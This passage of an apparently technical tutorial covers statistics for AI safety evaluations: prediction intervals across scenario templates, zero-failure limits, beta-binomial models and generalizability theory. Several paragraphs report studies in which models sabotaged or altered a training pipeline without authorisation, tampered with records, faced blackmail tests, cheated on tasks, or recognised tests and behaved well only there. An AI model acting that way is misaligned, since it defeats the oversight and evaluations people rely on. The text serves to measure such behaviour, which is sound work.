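$$\bar x\pm t_{k-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}=10\pm 2.365\times 14.3\times 1.06\approx 10\pm 36\text{ points}$$

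More templates narrow the interval for the average but hardly change the prediction interval. With 100 templates and the same spread, we would know the average to within about 3 points, but the rate on a new template could still differ from it by 28 points. Reporting only the narrower interval could lead readers to expect a failure rate near 10% on every new template.

The prediction interval runs from −26% to 46%, so symmetry is even less believable for this interval than for the one around the average. Under the mixed logistic model, 95% of template rates fall between almost 0% and about 84%, before allowing for uncertainty in the fit. The upper limit depends mainly on which curve the evaluator chose.

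A cruder method assumes only that the ninth template is exchangeable with the other eight, so each of the nine is equally likely to have the highest rate. The chance that the new one exceeds the current maximum of 40% is about one in nine, which makes 0% to 40% an 89% prediction interval. To reach 95%, the evaluators would need 19 templates. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't limit how far above 40% a new template's rate could be.

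### Choosing a method by the number of templates

| Method | 95% interval for the average in the invented test |
|---|---|
| All trials treated as independent | 8.7–11.3% |
| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | 1–19% |
| Resampling templates | 2–20% |
| t interval across templates, cut off at zero | 0–22% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0–23% |
| Beta-binomial, concentration prior with mean 10 | 4–30% |
| Mixed logistic model | 3–35% |
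| Beta-binomial, concentration prior with mean 1 | 5–39% |

With five or fewer templates, the most useful result is the list of rates for each template. Resampling is unsuitable, and although a t interval is possible, its multiplier is 2.78 for five templates and 4.30 for three, and it depends heavily on a normality assumption that nobody can check. Evaluators who need an interval should take the spread between templates from earlier tests of similar models, or report a Bayesian interval under several priors.

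The t interval across template rates is the best default for six to about fifteen templates. It needs no software, and its coverage was close to 95% in the simulations by Peng and colleagues. If templates have unequal numbers of trials, evaluators should use a corrected cluster-robust interval instead. When several templates have no failures and one or two have many, as in the invented test, the upper end of the t interval is likely to be too low, so evaluators should also fit a beta-binomial model under at least two priors.

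With around twenty templates, resampling intervals come within about two percentage points of the intended coverage, though the t interval is no harder to calculate. Mixed logistic models also become more attractive, because there are enough rates to check whether the assumed curve is plausible. If only one scenario in ten is of the kind that produces failures, a set of twenty templates will often include just one or two such scenarios, and the results of every method will depend on them.

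## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the model had passed all 2,000 trials of the invented test. The t interval and the bootstrap interval would both run from 0% to 0%, even though a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 2,000 trials about 82% of the time. Evaluators can get a sensible upper limit by finding the failure rate above which passing every trial would be very unlikely.

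### The rule of three

If the trials are independent and each has a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 2,000 trials the limit is 0.15%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of their examples. A contrast agent used in radiology caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent had caused none in its first 167. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If both agents were equally risky, there would still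 be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

In the invented test, the 0.15% is an upper limit on the average failure rate across the 200 variants that the evaluators ran. It holds even if some variants are riskier than others, because for a given average, such differences only make a result with no failures less likely. It does not apply to scenarios that nobody has written.

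### Counting clean templates

For a claim about other scenarios, the independent units are the eight templates. Let *q* be the chance that a new template from the same universe would produce at least one failure in 250 trials. Eight templates without a failure then give

$$(1-q)^8=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31.$$

If none of eight templates produces a failure, then at 95% confidence, up to 31% of similar templates could still produce failures under the same testing. The shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of templates, would give 38%, but Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it only for *n* above 30. To lower the limit to 5%, the evaluators would need 59 templates with no failures (ln 0.05/ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4).

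| Templates, all without failures | Upper 95% limit on the share that would produce failures |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits apply to the share of templates that would produce a failure, which depends on how many times the evaluators run each one. A template on which the model fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 22% chance of producing a failure in 250 runs. With more runs per template, the evaluators could detect rarer failures, but eight templates with no failures would still leave a limit of 31%.

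If we assume nothing about how failure rates are distributed across templates, 31% is also the upper limit on the average failure rate, because the model might fail every time on the bad templates. Both limits treat the eight templates as independent draws from the universe. If they were four pairs of near copies, the first row of the table would apply.

### A 2% failure rate that the test usually misses

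Suppose that one in 20 possible templates is like template 8, with a failure rate of 40%, and that the model never fails on the others. The average failure rate is then 2%. In 2,000 independent trials at that rate, we would expect 40 failures, and seeing none would be practically impossible.

But a test with eight templates has a 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% chance of including none of the bad ones. So in about two tests out of three, the evaluators would see no failures and could report an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate, even though the true average is 13 times as high.

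Lynch and colleagues give a real example of how little one scenario with no failures shows. In their fraud scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with company records in 20 runs, which puts the upper limit on its tampering rate in further runs of that scenario at 14%. In their scenario about a training pipeline, the same model blocked or changed the work without authorisation in 11 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. The two scenarios measure different behaviours, so the fraud result was not wrong, but it gave no sign of what the model would do in the training pipeline.

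Recent models have perfect scores on the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's auditing methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### The beta-binomial model

The limits of 0.15% and 31% rest on opposite assumptions about how much templates differ. The beta-binomial model, in which template rates follow a beta distribution, covers the cases in between. The density of that distribution at a rate *p* is

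$$f(p)=\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)},$$

where *B*(*a*, *b*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average rate is μ = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Given a template's rate, its failures follow a binomial distribution. The chance of no failures in *m* trials on one template is

$$P_0=\frac{b}{a+b}\times\frac{b+1}{a+b+1}\times\dots\times\frac{b+m-1}{a+b+m-1}.$$

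Each factor is the chance that the next trial is clean if all earlier trials on that template were clean. The factors rise towards 1 because every clean trial makes it more likely that the template is safe. With an average rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.226, for example, the chance of failure on the next trial falls from 1% at the start to 0.03% after 100 clean trials. Later trials on the same template therefore add little evidence.

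The chance that all *k* templates are clean is *P*₀ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives an upper limit on μ for any assumed ρ. The table lists these limits for eight templates with 250 clean trials each.

| Assumed ρ | Upper 95% limit on the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 0.226 | 2.4% |
| 0.35 | 3.9% |
| 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 15% |
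| 1 | 31% |

The limit in the top row comes from the rule of three. In the bottom row, the model either always fails or never fails on a given template, so the limit comes from the number of templates.

The limits between these extremes also depend on the shape of the beta distribution. Suppose a fifth of all templates had a failure rate of 40% and the rest had a failure rate of zero. The average failure rate would be 8% and ρ would be about 0.35. In 17% of tests, all eight templates would have a failure rate of zero, and evaluators who assumed a beta distribution with the correct ρ would report an upper limit of about 4%, half the true average. Their nominal 95% limit would be too low in at least 17% of tests.

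### Where the correlation has to come from

A test with no failures can't show which row of the table applies. The estimated variance is zero both between templates and between single trials, so the correlation can't be calculated. The beta-binomial model doesn't help, because a very low average failure rate makes a test with no failures almost certain whatever the value of ρ.

Some default procedures imply a value of ρ without making it obvious. The health-survey standard of Parker and colleagues uses the nominal sample size when there are no failures. Doing the same for a test built from templates would amount to assuming that ρ is 0.

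Evaluators can instead take ρ from an earlier test in which models did fail. The pilot with office agents gave about 0.35 for unsafe actions, which would put the limit for the invented test at 3.9%. But the correlation differs between models and tends to be lower when failures are rare, so evaluators should report limits for several values of ρ and say where each value came from.

A Bayesian analysis also has to assume a prior. After eight templates with no failures, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 28% on the share of templates that would produce failures. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives 21%. Winkler and colleagues point out that both priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which few people would believe about a rare event.

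They prefer a prior based on what people know. For the new contrast agent, they chose one whose average equaled the old agent's risk and which gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper limit after 167 patients fell from 1.8% to 0.11%. The prior is reasonable if doctors have good reason to expect the new agent to resemble the old one, but most of the reduction comes from that expectation.

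A high upper limit isn't always the cautious choice either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on expert advice gave 5.3%. Similarly, if safety evaluators assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a judge that had never raised a false alarm, they would be too quick to dismiss the first failure it reported.

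### Kaur's thresholds for an informative clean result

Kaur inverts the rule of three to find how many clean trials it takes to make a given failure rate implausible. A model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials in a row. For a model with a 0.1% failure rate, it takes 2,995 trials to bring the chance below 5%. AdvBench's 520 prompts are therefore enough to make a 1% rate implausible, but a model with a 0.1% rate would pass all of them 59% of the time.

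Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses, for example that the failure rate is 1% or half that. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower one:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^n$$

A run of 458 independent trials with no failures is one tenth as likely at a failure rate of 1% as at 0.5%. An evaluator who initially considered the two rates equally likely would then consider 1% ten times less likely than 0.5%. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% equally well would take 4,602 trials with no failures.

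| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Less than a 5% chance of a clean test at the higher rate | Odds shift by a factor of 2 | Odds shift by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 trials | 138 trials | 458 trials |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. With 520 trials, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure would be if the higher rate is 1%, but weaker if that rate is below about 0.13%. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean trials shift the odds by less than a factor of two, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

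All these figures assume that trials are approximately independent and have the same failure rate. Kaur notes that any positive correlation between trials makes a test with no failures more likely at a given average rate, so more trials are needed. The increase depends on how the trials are spread across templates. With ρ at 0.226 and 250 trials per template, evaluators using the beta-binomial model need 20 templates (5,000 trials) instead of Kaur's 299 trials, and 197 templates (about 49,000 trials) instead of 2,995. With one trial per template, Kaur's figures still apply, but evaluators then need 299 or 2,995 templates.

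### Deliberately severe templates

Evaluators often write templates that make misbehaviour tempting and easy. They can reply that passing eight of these is better evidence than passing eight random ones. Kaur's argument supports them, under certain conditions. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an unsafe model fails a trial and *q*₀ the chance that an acceptable model does. One clean trial multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

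$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If the failure rates *q*₁ and *q*₀ are 90% and 10%, a single clean trial cuts the odds by a factor of nine. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean trials.

A clean trial is evidence of safety only if unsafe models fail the template more often than acceptable ones do. If both kinds fail 90% of the time, a clean trial is equally likely from either and provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. Tuning a template until some model fails can raise both failure rates, so a high failure rate is not enough to show that the template is a good test.

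Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, a model that evaluators know will misbehave. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A control also tests the judge. When Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research, their judge model flagged some runs, but all the ones that people checked were false alarms. Without a confirmed case, the team found it hard to tune the judge and relied on human review. But checking flagged runs can't show how many real cases the judge missed. If a judge catches only half the failures, the rule-of-three limit for the invented test doubles to 0.3%.

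A template that often makes the control fail may still be a weak test of the model under test. In the pipeline scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. But the researchers developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they haven't found the version most likely to make it fail.

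Trials without failures count as separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Kaur gives the example of an expert who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the model's last answer. All hundred prompts count as one trial, and a second trial would mean starting again with a different expert or random seed.

A model that recognises tests creates a similar dependence between templates. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising all eight templates as tests and behaving well throughout. It would then pass the whole test at least 20% of the time, so a clean result could cut the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five.

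## Comparing models on the same templates

A company choosing between two models may only need to know which one fails less often. If it runs both on the same templates, it can sometimes estimate the difference between their failure rates much more precisely than either rate.

In the table below, model A is the one from the invented test. Models B and C, also invented, both fail in 15% of trials.

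| Template (invented test) | A | B | C | B − A | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 40% | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4 | −6 |
| 6 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 22% | 24% | 10% | 2 | −12 |
| 8 | 40% | 48% | 20% | 8 | −20 |
| Average | 10% | 15% | 15% | 5 | 5 |
| Standard error, points | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 6.9 |

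B failed more often than A on all eight templates, and a t interval calculated from the eight differences is 5 ± 2.7 points. The separate t intervals for A and B, 0% to 22% and 2% to 28%, overlap so much that they could make the comparison look inconclusive. For C and A, the t interval calculated from the differences is 5 ± 16 points, because C does much worse than A on some templates and much better on others. Another eight templates could easily reverse the order of A and C.

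### What cancels from a difference

When every model runs on every template, models are crossed with templates. The failure rate of model *i* on template *t* is then

$$X_{it}=\mu+\alpha_i+\tau_t+(\alpha\tau)_{it}+e_{it}.$$

μ is the average over all models and templates, and α is how far a model's average is above or below μ. The template effect τ is positive if models generally fail more often on that template. The interaction ατ is the part of a result specific to one model on one template, as in C's 40% on template 1. The last term is chance error from the particular variants and runs.

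Subtracting one model's average over *k* templates from another's gives

$$\bar X_1-\bar X_2=(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)+\frac1k\sum_t\bigl[(\alpha\tau)_{1t}-(\alpha\tau)_{2t}\bigr]+\frac1k\sum_t(e_{1t}-e_{2t}).$$

The template effect has disappeared because it is the same for both models. The interaction remains, since each model has its own. If σ²_MT is the variance of the interaction and σ²_e that of the chance error, the variance of the difference is

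$$\frac{2(\sigma^2_{MT}+\sigma^2_e)}{k}.$$

A test of a single model can't separate τ from ατ. It estimates only their sum, which is 0.020 in the invented test. Suppose a study of many models splits this into 0.012 for templates in general and 0.008 for the interaction. Averaged over a template's 25 variants and 250 trials, the chance error is 0.010/25 + 0.060/250 = 0.00064. The standard error of a difference between two models is then √(2 × (0.008 + 0.00064)/8), or about 4.6 points.

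Using the same templates for every model reduces the standard error more when the interaction between model and template is smaller. If each model had its own eight templates, the standard error of the difference between two models would be 7.2 points. With shared templates, it would be only 1.3 points if the whole template variance of 0.020 came from differences in difficulty that are the same for every model. It would stay at 7.2 points if the whole 0.020 were interaction.

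Part of the model-by-template interaction comes from measuring in percentage points. Suppose one model has twice the odds of failure of another on every template. The worse model fails 2% of the time on a template where the better one fails 1% of the time, and 57% of the time where the better one fails 40%. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale, but the gap ranges from 1 to 17 percentage points. The average gap therefore still depends on which templates the evaluators wrote.

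Adding templates reduces the error from the model-by-template interaction only if the interaction's effects differ in sign from template to template. The standard error doesn't account for the bias against model A that comes from tuning every template until A fails, or for the bias in favor of a model that was trained on similar scenarios.

### Two reliability coefficients

Generalizability theory summarizes a crossed study with two coefficients between 0 and 1. Let σ²_M be the variance of the models' true average failure rates and σ²_T the variance of the template effect. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, is for ranking models, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, is for judging absolute levels:

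$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}+\sigma^2_e}{k}},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_{MT}+\sigma^2_e}{k}}.$$

Only Φ has the template effect in its denominator. An unusually hard set of templates raises every model's failure rate without changing their order. This doesn't affect which of five models is chosen as the safest, but it can decide whether a model meets a rule that allows release only if it fails less than 5% of the time.

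Suppose the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, so that σ²_M is 0.0036. With the invented components and eight templates,

$$G=\frac{0.0036}{0.0036+0.00108}\approx 0.77,\qquad \Phi=\frac{0.0036}{0.0036+0.00258}\approx 0.58.$$

A *G* of 0.77 means that the models' averages on these eight templates would correlate at about 0.77 with their averages on another eight. Even unlimited runs of the same variants would barely change *G*.

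Both coefficients depend on which models are in the study. If the models' true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 6, *G* would fall to 0.27 and Φ to 0.13, even though the templates and their errors would be the same. A developer can therefore raise a leaderboard's reliability coefficients by adding a few very bad models. The standard error of a difference is 4.6 points whether the standard deviation is 2 or 6, so it is more useful than *G* for choosing between two particular models.

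The same problem can affect the best models within a single study. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark may have high overall reliability and still fail to separate the strongest models, because they answer nearly every question correctly. In a safety test, a template that no leading model ever fails cannot help rank those models.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's "generalizability coefficient" includes the variance between items in its denominator, so by the usual definitions it is a dependability coefficient.

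### Pupils, paper towels and sow bugs

Educational researchers found a large interaction of this kind when they began assessing pupils with practical tasks. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) had 186 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils each do three science tasks. The pupils measured how much water different paper towels absorb, worked out which electrical parts were inside a sealed box, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places and light or dark ones.

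Most of the measurement error came from the choice of tasks. Pupils' performance varied considerably from task to task, so a different set of three could have ranked them differently. In a journal article on this research, the team concluded that reliably measuring a pupil's achievement in science or mathematics requires a large number of tasks.

The tutorial *Generalizability theory and example* describes a Californian science assessment in which pupils rotated through five stations at intervals of about 15 minutes. The five tasks took each pupil well over an hour, whereas a multiple-choice test could have covered dozens of questions in that time. Evaluators who write agentic templates face a similar trade-off between how realistic their templates are and how many they can use.

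Cronbach and three colleagues objected in 1997 that the tasks might not be the source of the variation in scores. According to *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up, they pointed out that pupils typically do each task on only one occasion. A pupil who does badly on the sow bug task may be weak at that task, or might have done well on another day, and a single attempt can't show which. Repeating a task with children is awkward because they remember it. A language model starts each run afresh, so safety evaluators can easily separate the two explanations by running every model several times on every template.

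The 1993 article also found that the same pupils got different results when they were assessed in different ways. There is similar evidence for language models.

### One fine-tuned model in five business settings

Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training by reinforcement learning, using Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five business scenarios and about 100 tasks in each. The benchmark measures how often an agent completes its task, not how often it does harm, but the same statistics apply.

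| Scenario | Success before | Success after | Gain, points | Published standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Consulting services | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 | 1.2 |

The average gain is 9.0 points. If the claim covers only these five scenarios, its standard error comes from combining the five published ones:

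$$\frac{\sqrt{1.1^2+1.1^2+1.1^2+0.8^2+1.2^2}}{5}\approx 0.5.$$

If we treat the five scenarios as a sample of business settings in general, the standard error depends on how much the gain varies between scenarios. The gains have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the standard error is 3.8/√5 ≈ 1.7 points. With the t multiplier for five scenarios, 2.78, the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from about 4 to 14 points.

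So the training probably helps in settings of this kind, but by an uncertain amount. The prediction interval for one new scenario is about −2 to 20 points, and a firm in a sixth line of business therefore can't rule out getting no benefit from the upgrade.

Using the same scenarios for both versions still made the estimated gain much more precise. Success rates varied more across scenarios than the gains did, and retail was the easiest scenario for both versions. If each version had run on its own five scenarios, with the same spread in success rates, the standard error of the gain would have been about 4.1 points instead of 1.7, and an average gain of 9 points would not have been clearly different from zero.

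The published standard errors also treat the tasks within each scenario as fixed, since they match what randomness between runs alone would produce with 20 runs per task. The training affected tasks very unevenly. The observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. The change was statistically significant for 164 tasks, when chance would produce about 25. Generalizing even to new banking tasks would therefore require a standard error larger than 1.2 points.

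### Safety rankings that depend on the benchmark

*Safety Under Scaffolding* uses a crossed design with whole benchmarks in place of templates. It tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless or missing refusals, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions). Each model answered in four software setups, which gave 62,808 responses, or 60,112 after faulty records were removed.

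The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in whether a response was safe, and the choice of model explained 1.5%. A benchmark that is harder for all models does not affect comparisons between them, so the 1.5% should instead be compared with the model × benchmark interaction, which explained 1.9%. Differences between models that were specific to a benchmark therefore mattered slightly more than differences in their general level of safety.

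The sycophancy results show how easily a ranking of models can change. The table gives the share of answers in which each of two models resisted the user's opinion.

| Questions and format | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, multiple choice | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| Same 500, with the question split into parts for separate calls | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| 70 questions, multiple choice | 42.1% | 57.1% |
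| Same 70, open-ended | 75.0% | 60.0% |

Claude is ahead in the first and last rows, and GPT-5.2 is ahead in the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there are only seventy questions. A judge model scored the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the last two rows differ in scoring as well as format.

The models' safety rates, averaged over the four benchmarks and four setups, had a *G* of about 0.25, with a very wide interval because there were only five models. The published estimates imply that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the difference between two models' measured averages has a standard error of about 6.4 points. A 5-point gap in the overall average is therefore weak evidence about which model would be safer on other benchmarks. By the study's estimate, using 12 benchmarks and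 eight setups would raise *G* to 0.51.

An earlier version of the study reported a *G* of zero and concluded that safety rankings reverse completely across benchmarks. But 2,000 of the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro were later found to have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the faulty records and leaving Gemini out of this calculation raised the estimate to 0.25. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark instead gives 0.58. There is good evidence that rankings depend on the benchmark, but the claim that they reverse completely was too strong.

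Wang and colleagues saw something similar with agent-safety benchmarks. Among the first seven models they tested, those that completed fewer harmful tasks in AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, a test in which a model judges records of what other agents did. The rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

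The 18 models still ranked differently on each benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A developer who chose a model by one of these scores could make a poor choice by the other. However, the apparent pattern behind such disagreements disappeared in the larger sample. Neither a few models nor a few templates are enough to establish such a pattern.

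### Small gaps on a leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard lists how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 equally weighted scenarios. Model P cheats in 0.8% of runs, Q in 4%, R in 8% and S in 51%.

A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. Q's whole score could therefore come from a single scenario, and so could the 3.2-point gap between P and Q.

The estimate of the gap on these 25 scenarios could still be very precise. With 1,000 runs per model, for example, its standard error would be at most about 0.7 points. The strength of the evidence that P would also cheat less in other scenarios depends on how the gap is distributed across these 25. If it all comes from one scenario, the standard error across scenarios is also 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 10 points. If Q cheats slightly more often in nearly every scenario, the same 3.2-point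 gap would be strong evidence of a general difference.

In an intermediate case, the gap comes in equal parts from a few scenarios and is zero in the rest. The t interval then excludes zero with at least four such scenarios. The sign-flipping test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, requires at least six. The gap between Q and R is 4 points, so it too could come from one scenario.

Model S's score of 51% requires cheating in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios, while P's 0.8% is equivalent to cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario. This gap of 50 points is far too large to result from one or two unlucky choices of scenario, however the failures are distributed. Such a leaderboard can therefore reliably separate the best models from the worst, but the order of the best few may depend on a single scenario.

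## Dividing a budget between templates, variants and runs

More scenarios would help to separate the best few models on a leaderboard, but writing them takes money that could pay for runs. A D study uses the variance components from a G study to predict the standard error for other numbers of templates, variants and runs, so evaluators can compare these options before spending the money.

### Predicting the precision of other designs

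With the invented test's components, a design with *k* templates, *b* variants of each and *c* runs of each variant has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.020}{k}+\frac{0.010}{kb}+\frac{0.060}{kbc}}.$$

| Templates × variants × runs (invented test) | Trials | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 25 × 10 (the original design) | 2,000 | 5.1 |
| 8 × 25 × 20 | 4,000 | 5.1 |
| 8 × 250 × 1 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
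| 16 × 25 × 5 | 2,000 | 3.6 |
| 40 × 50 × 1 | 2,000 | 2.3 |

Doubling the runs takes 2,000 extra trials and lowers the standard error only from 5.08 to 5.06 points. Spreading the original 2,000 trials over 40 templates lowers it to 2.3 points. Eight templates give only a rough estimate of the template component, so the 2.3 could be anything from 1.6 to 4.6, but at either extreme, adding templates still reduces the standard error more than adding runs.

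For a fixed number of trials, running many variants once each is better than running a few repeatedly, because each new variant helps average out differences between variants as well as chance variation between runs.

The calculation also needs to account for judges. If judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 3 points and one judge scores everything, the standard error of the 40-template design rises from 2.3 points to 3.8. Having three judges score the same records would lower it to 2.9 without any new runs. With eight templates, the two extra judges would lower it only from 5.9 to 5.4.

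### The best number of trials per template

The table ignores the cost of writing templates. Let a template cost *c*_T and a trial *c*_R. Let σ²_B be the variance between templates and σ²_W the variance of trials within a template. With *k* templates and *m* trials on each, every trial using a new variant,

$$\text{variance}=\frac1k\left(\sigma^2_B+\frac{\sigma^2_W}{m}\right),\qquad \text{cost}=k\,(c_T+m\,c_R).$$

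Multiplying the two removes *k*:

$$\text{variance}\times\text{cost}=\sigma^2_B c_T+\sigma^2_W c_R+m\,\sigma^2_B c_R+\frac{\sigma^2_W c_T}{m}.$$

For a given budget, the variance is lowest where this product is lowest. Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One grows with *m* and the other shrinks, and multiplying them together gives a constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

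$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\times\frac{\sigma^2_W}{\sigma^2_B}}.$$

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. A richer evaluator should buy more templates and run each of them the same number of times.

In the invented test, σ²_B is 0.020 and σ²_W is 0.010 + 0.060 = 0.070. If writing a template costs as much as 50 trials, the best number of trials per template is √(50 × 0.070/0.020) ≈ 13. The original design, with 8 templates and 250 variants of each, would cost as much as 2,400 trials. The same budget pays for 38 templates with 13 trials each. This reduces the standard error from 5.0 points to 2.6 and the 95% t interval from ±12 points to ±5, although the number of trials falls from 2,000 to 494. The better plan spends 79% of the budget on writing templates, compared with 17% in the original.

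The gain is much smaller if templates are expensive. If each template costs as much as 500 trials, the original design costs as much as 6,000 trials, and the best use of that budget is 11 templates with 42 trials each.

| Cost of a template, in trials | Best number of trials per template | Templates for the price of the original design | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 130 | 1.6 |
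| 50 | 13 | 38 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 42 | 11 | 4.4 |

An evaluator doesn't need precise inputs to divide the budget well. When a template costs as much as 50 trials, any number from 5 to 30 trials per template gives a standard error within about 8% of the lowest possible. Uncertainty about the template variance component moves the best number of trials per template only between about 6 and 20.

Agent trials can also require a lot of resources. In *ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether agents harm work already in progress, every run needs a fresh software environment, an existing workload, a complete agent trajectory and separate grading of the old and new tasks. The more resources a trial requires relative to a template, the fewer trials each template should get.

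If people must check every variant, a few repeat runs become worthwhile. The same formula gives the best number of runs per variant, with the cost of checking a variant in place of the cost of a template. If checking a variant costs as much as five trials, that number is √(5 × 0.060/0.010), or about five.

Brooks derived a procedure for this kind of budget problem in 1955, according to Headrick and Zumbo (2005). Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, solved it for crossed designs and noted its similarity to survey sampling problems. One of his examples is an essay exam with a budget of $3,000, in which each question costs $40. If a rater charges $80 to mark all the students' answers to one question, the best plan has 8 questions and 4 raters. If each rater instead charges a flat $80 for the whole exam, the best plan has about 40 questions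 and 17 raters. The first case is closer to an AI evaluation scored by judge models, because each record a judge model reads adds to the cost.

### Published D studies

Messing predicted the standard errors of 360 designs for rating the AILuminate responses. The baseline design used 141 items, one judge model and one wording of its instructions. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the baseline cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

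Nine times as many independent ratings would have cut the error by 67%. The actual reduction was smaller because tripling the judges divides the judge variance by only three, and the items stayed the same. At the original budget, trading some items for more judges would cut the error by 9%. This trade suits a test with well over a hundred items and a single judge, but not one with eight templates.

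In Messing's D study, the recommended plan for MMLU, which needs no judge, was to add questions first. At the same budget, running each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that plan's. Once all 200 available questions were in use, spending the rest of the budget on other wordings of the prompt eventually cut the error to half that of a plan with only one wording.

Kishore planned designs for the simulated ratings of language learners' writing, with the models as raters. The table shows how reliably each design would rank the learners' responses.

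| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per response | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 |

Five repeat runs raised the coefficient only from .74 to .78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raised it to .88. Repeat runs of a single configuration agreed closely, with a typical coefficient of .93, so a researcher who checked only this agreement would have thought one configuration was enough. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the numbers illustrate the method and aren't evidence about how much real models vary.

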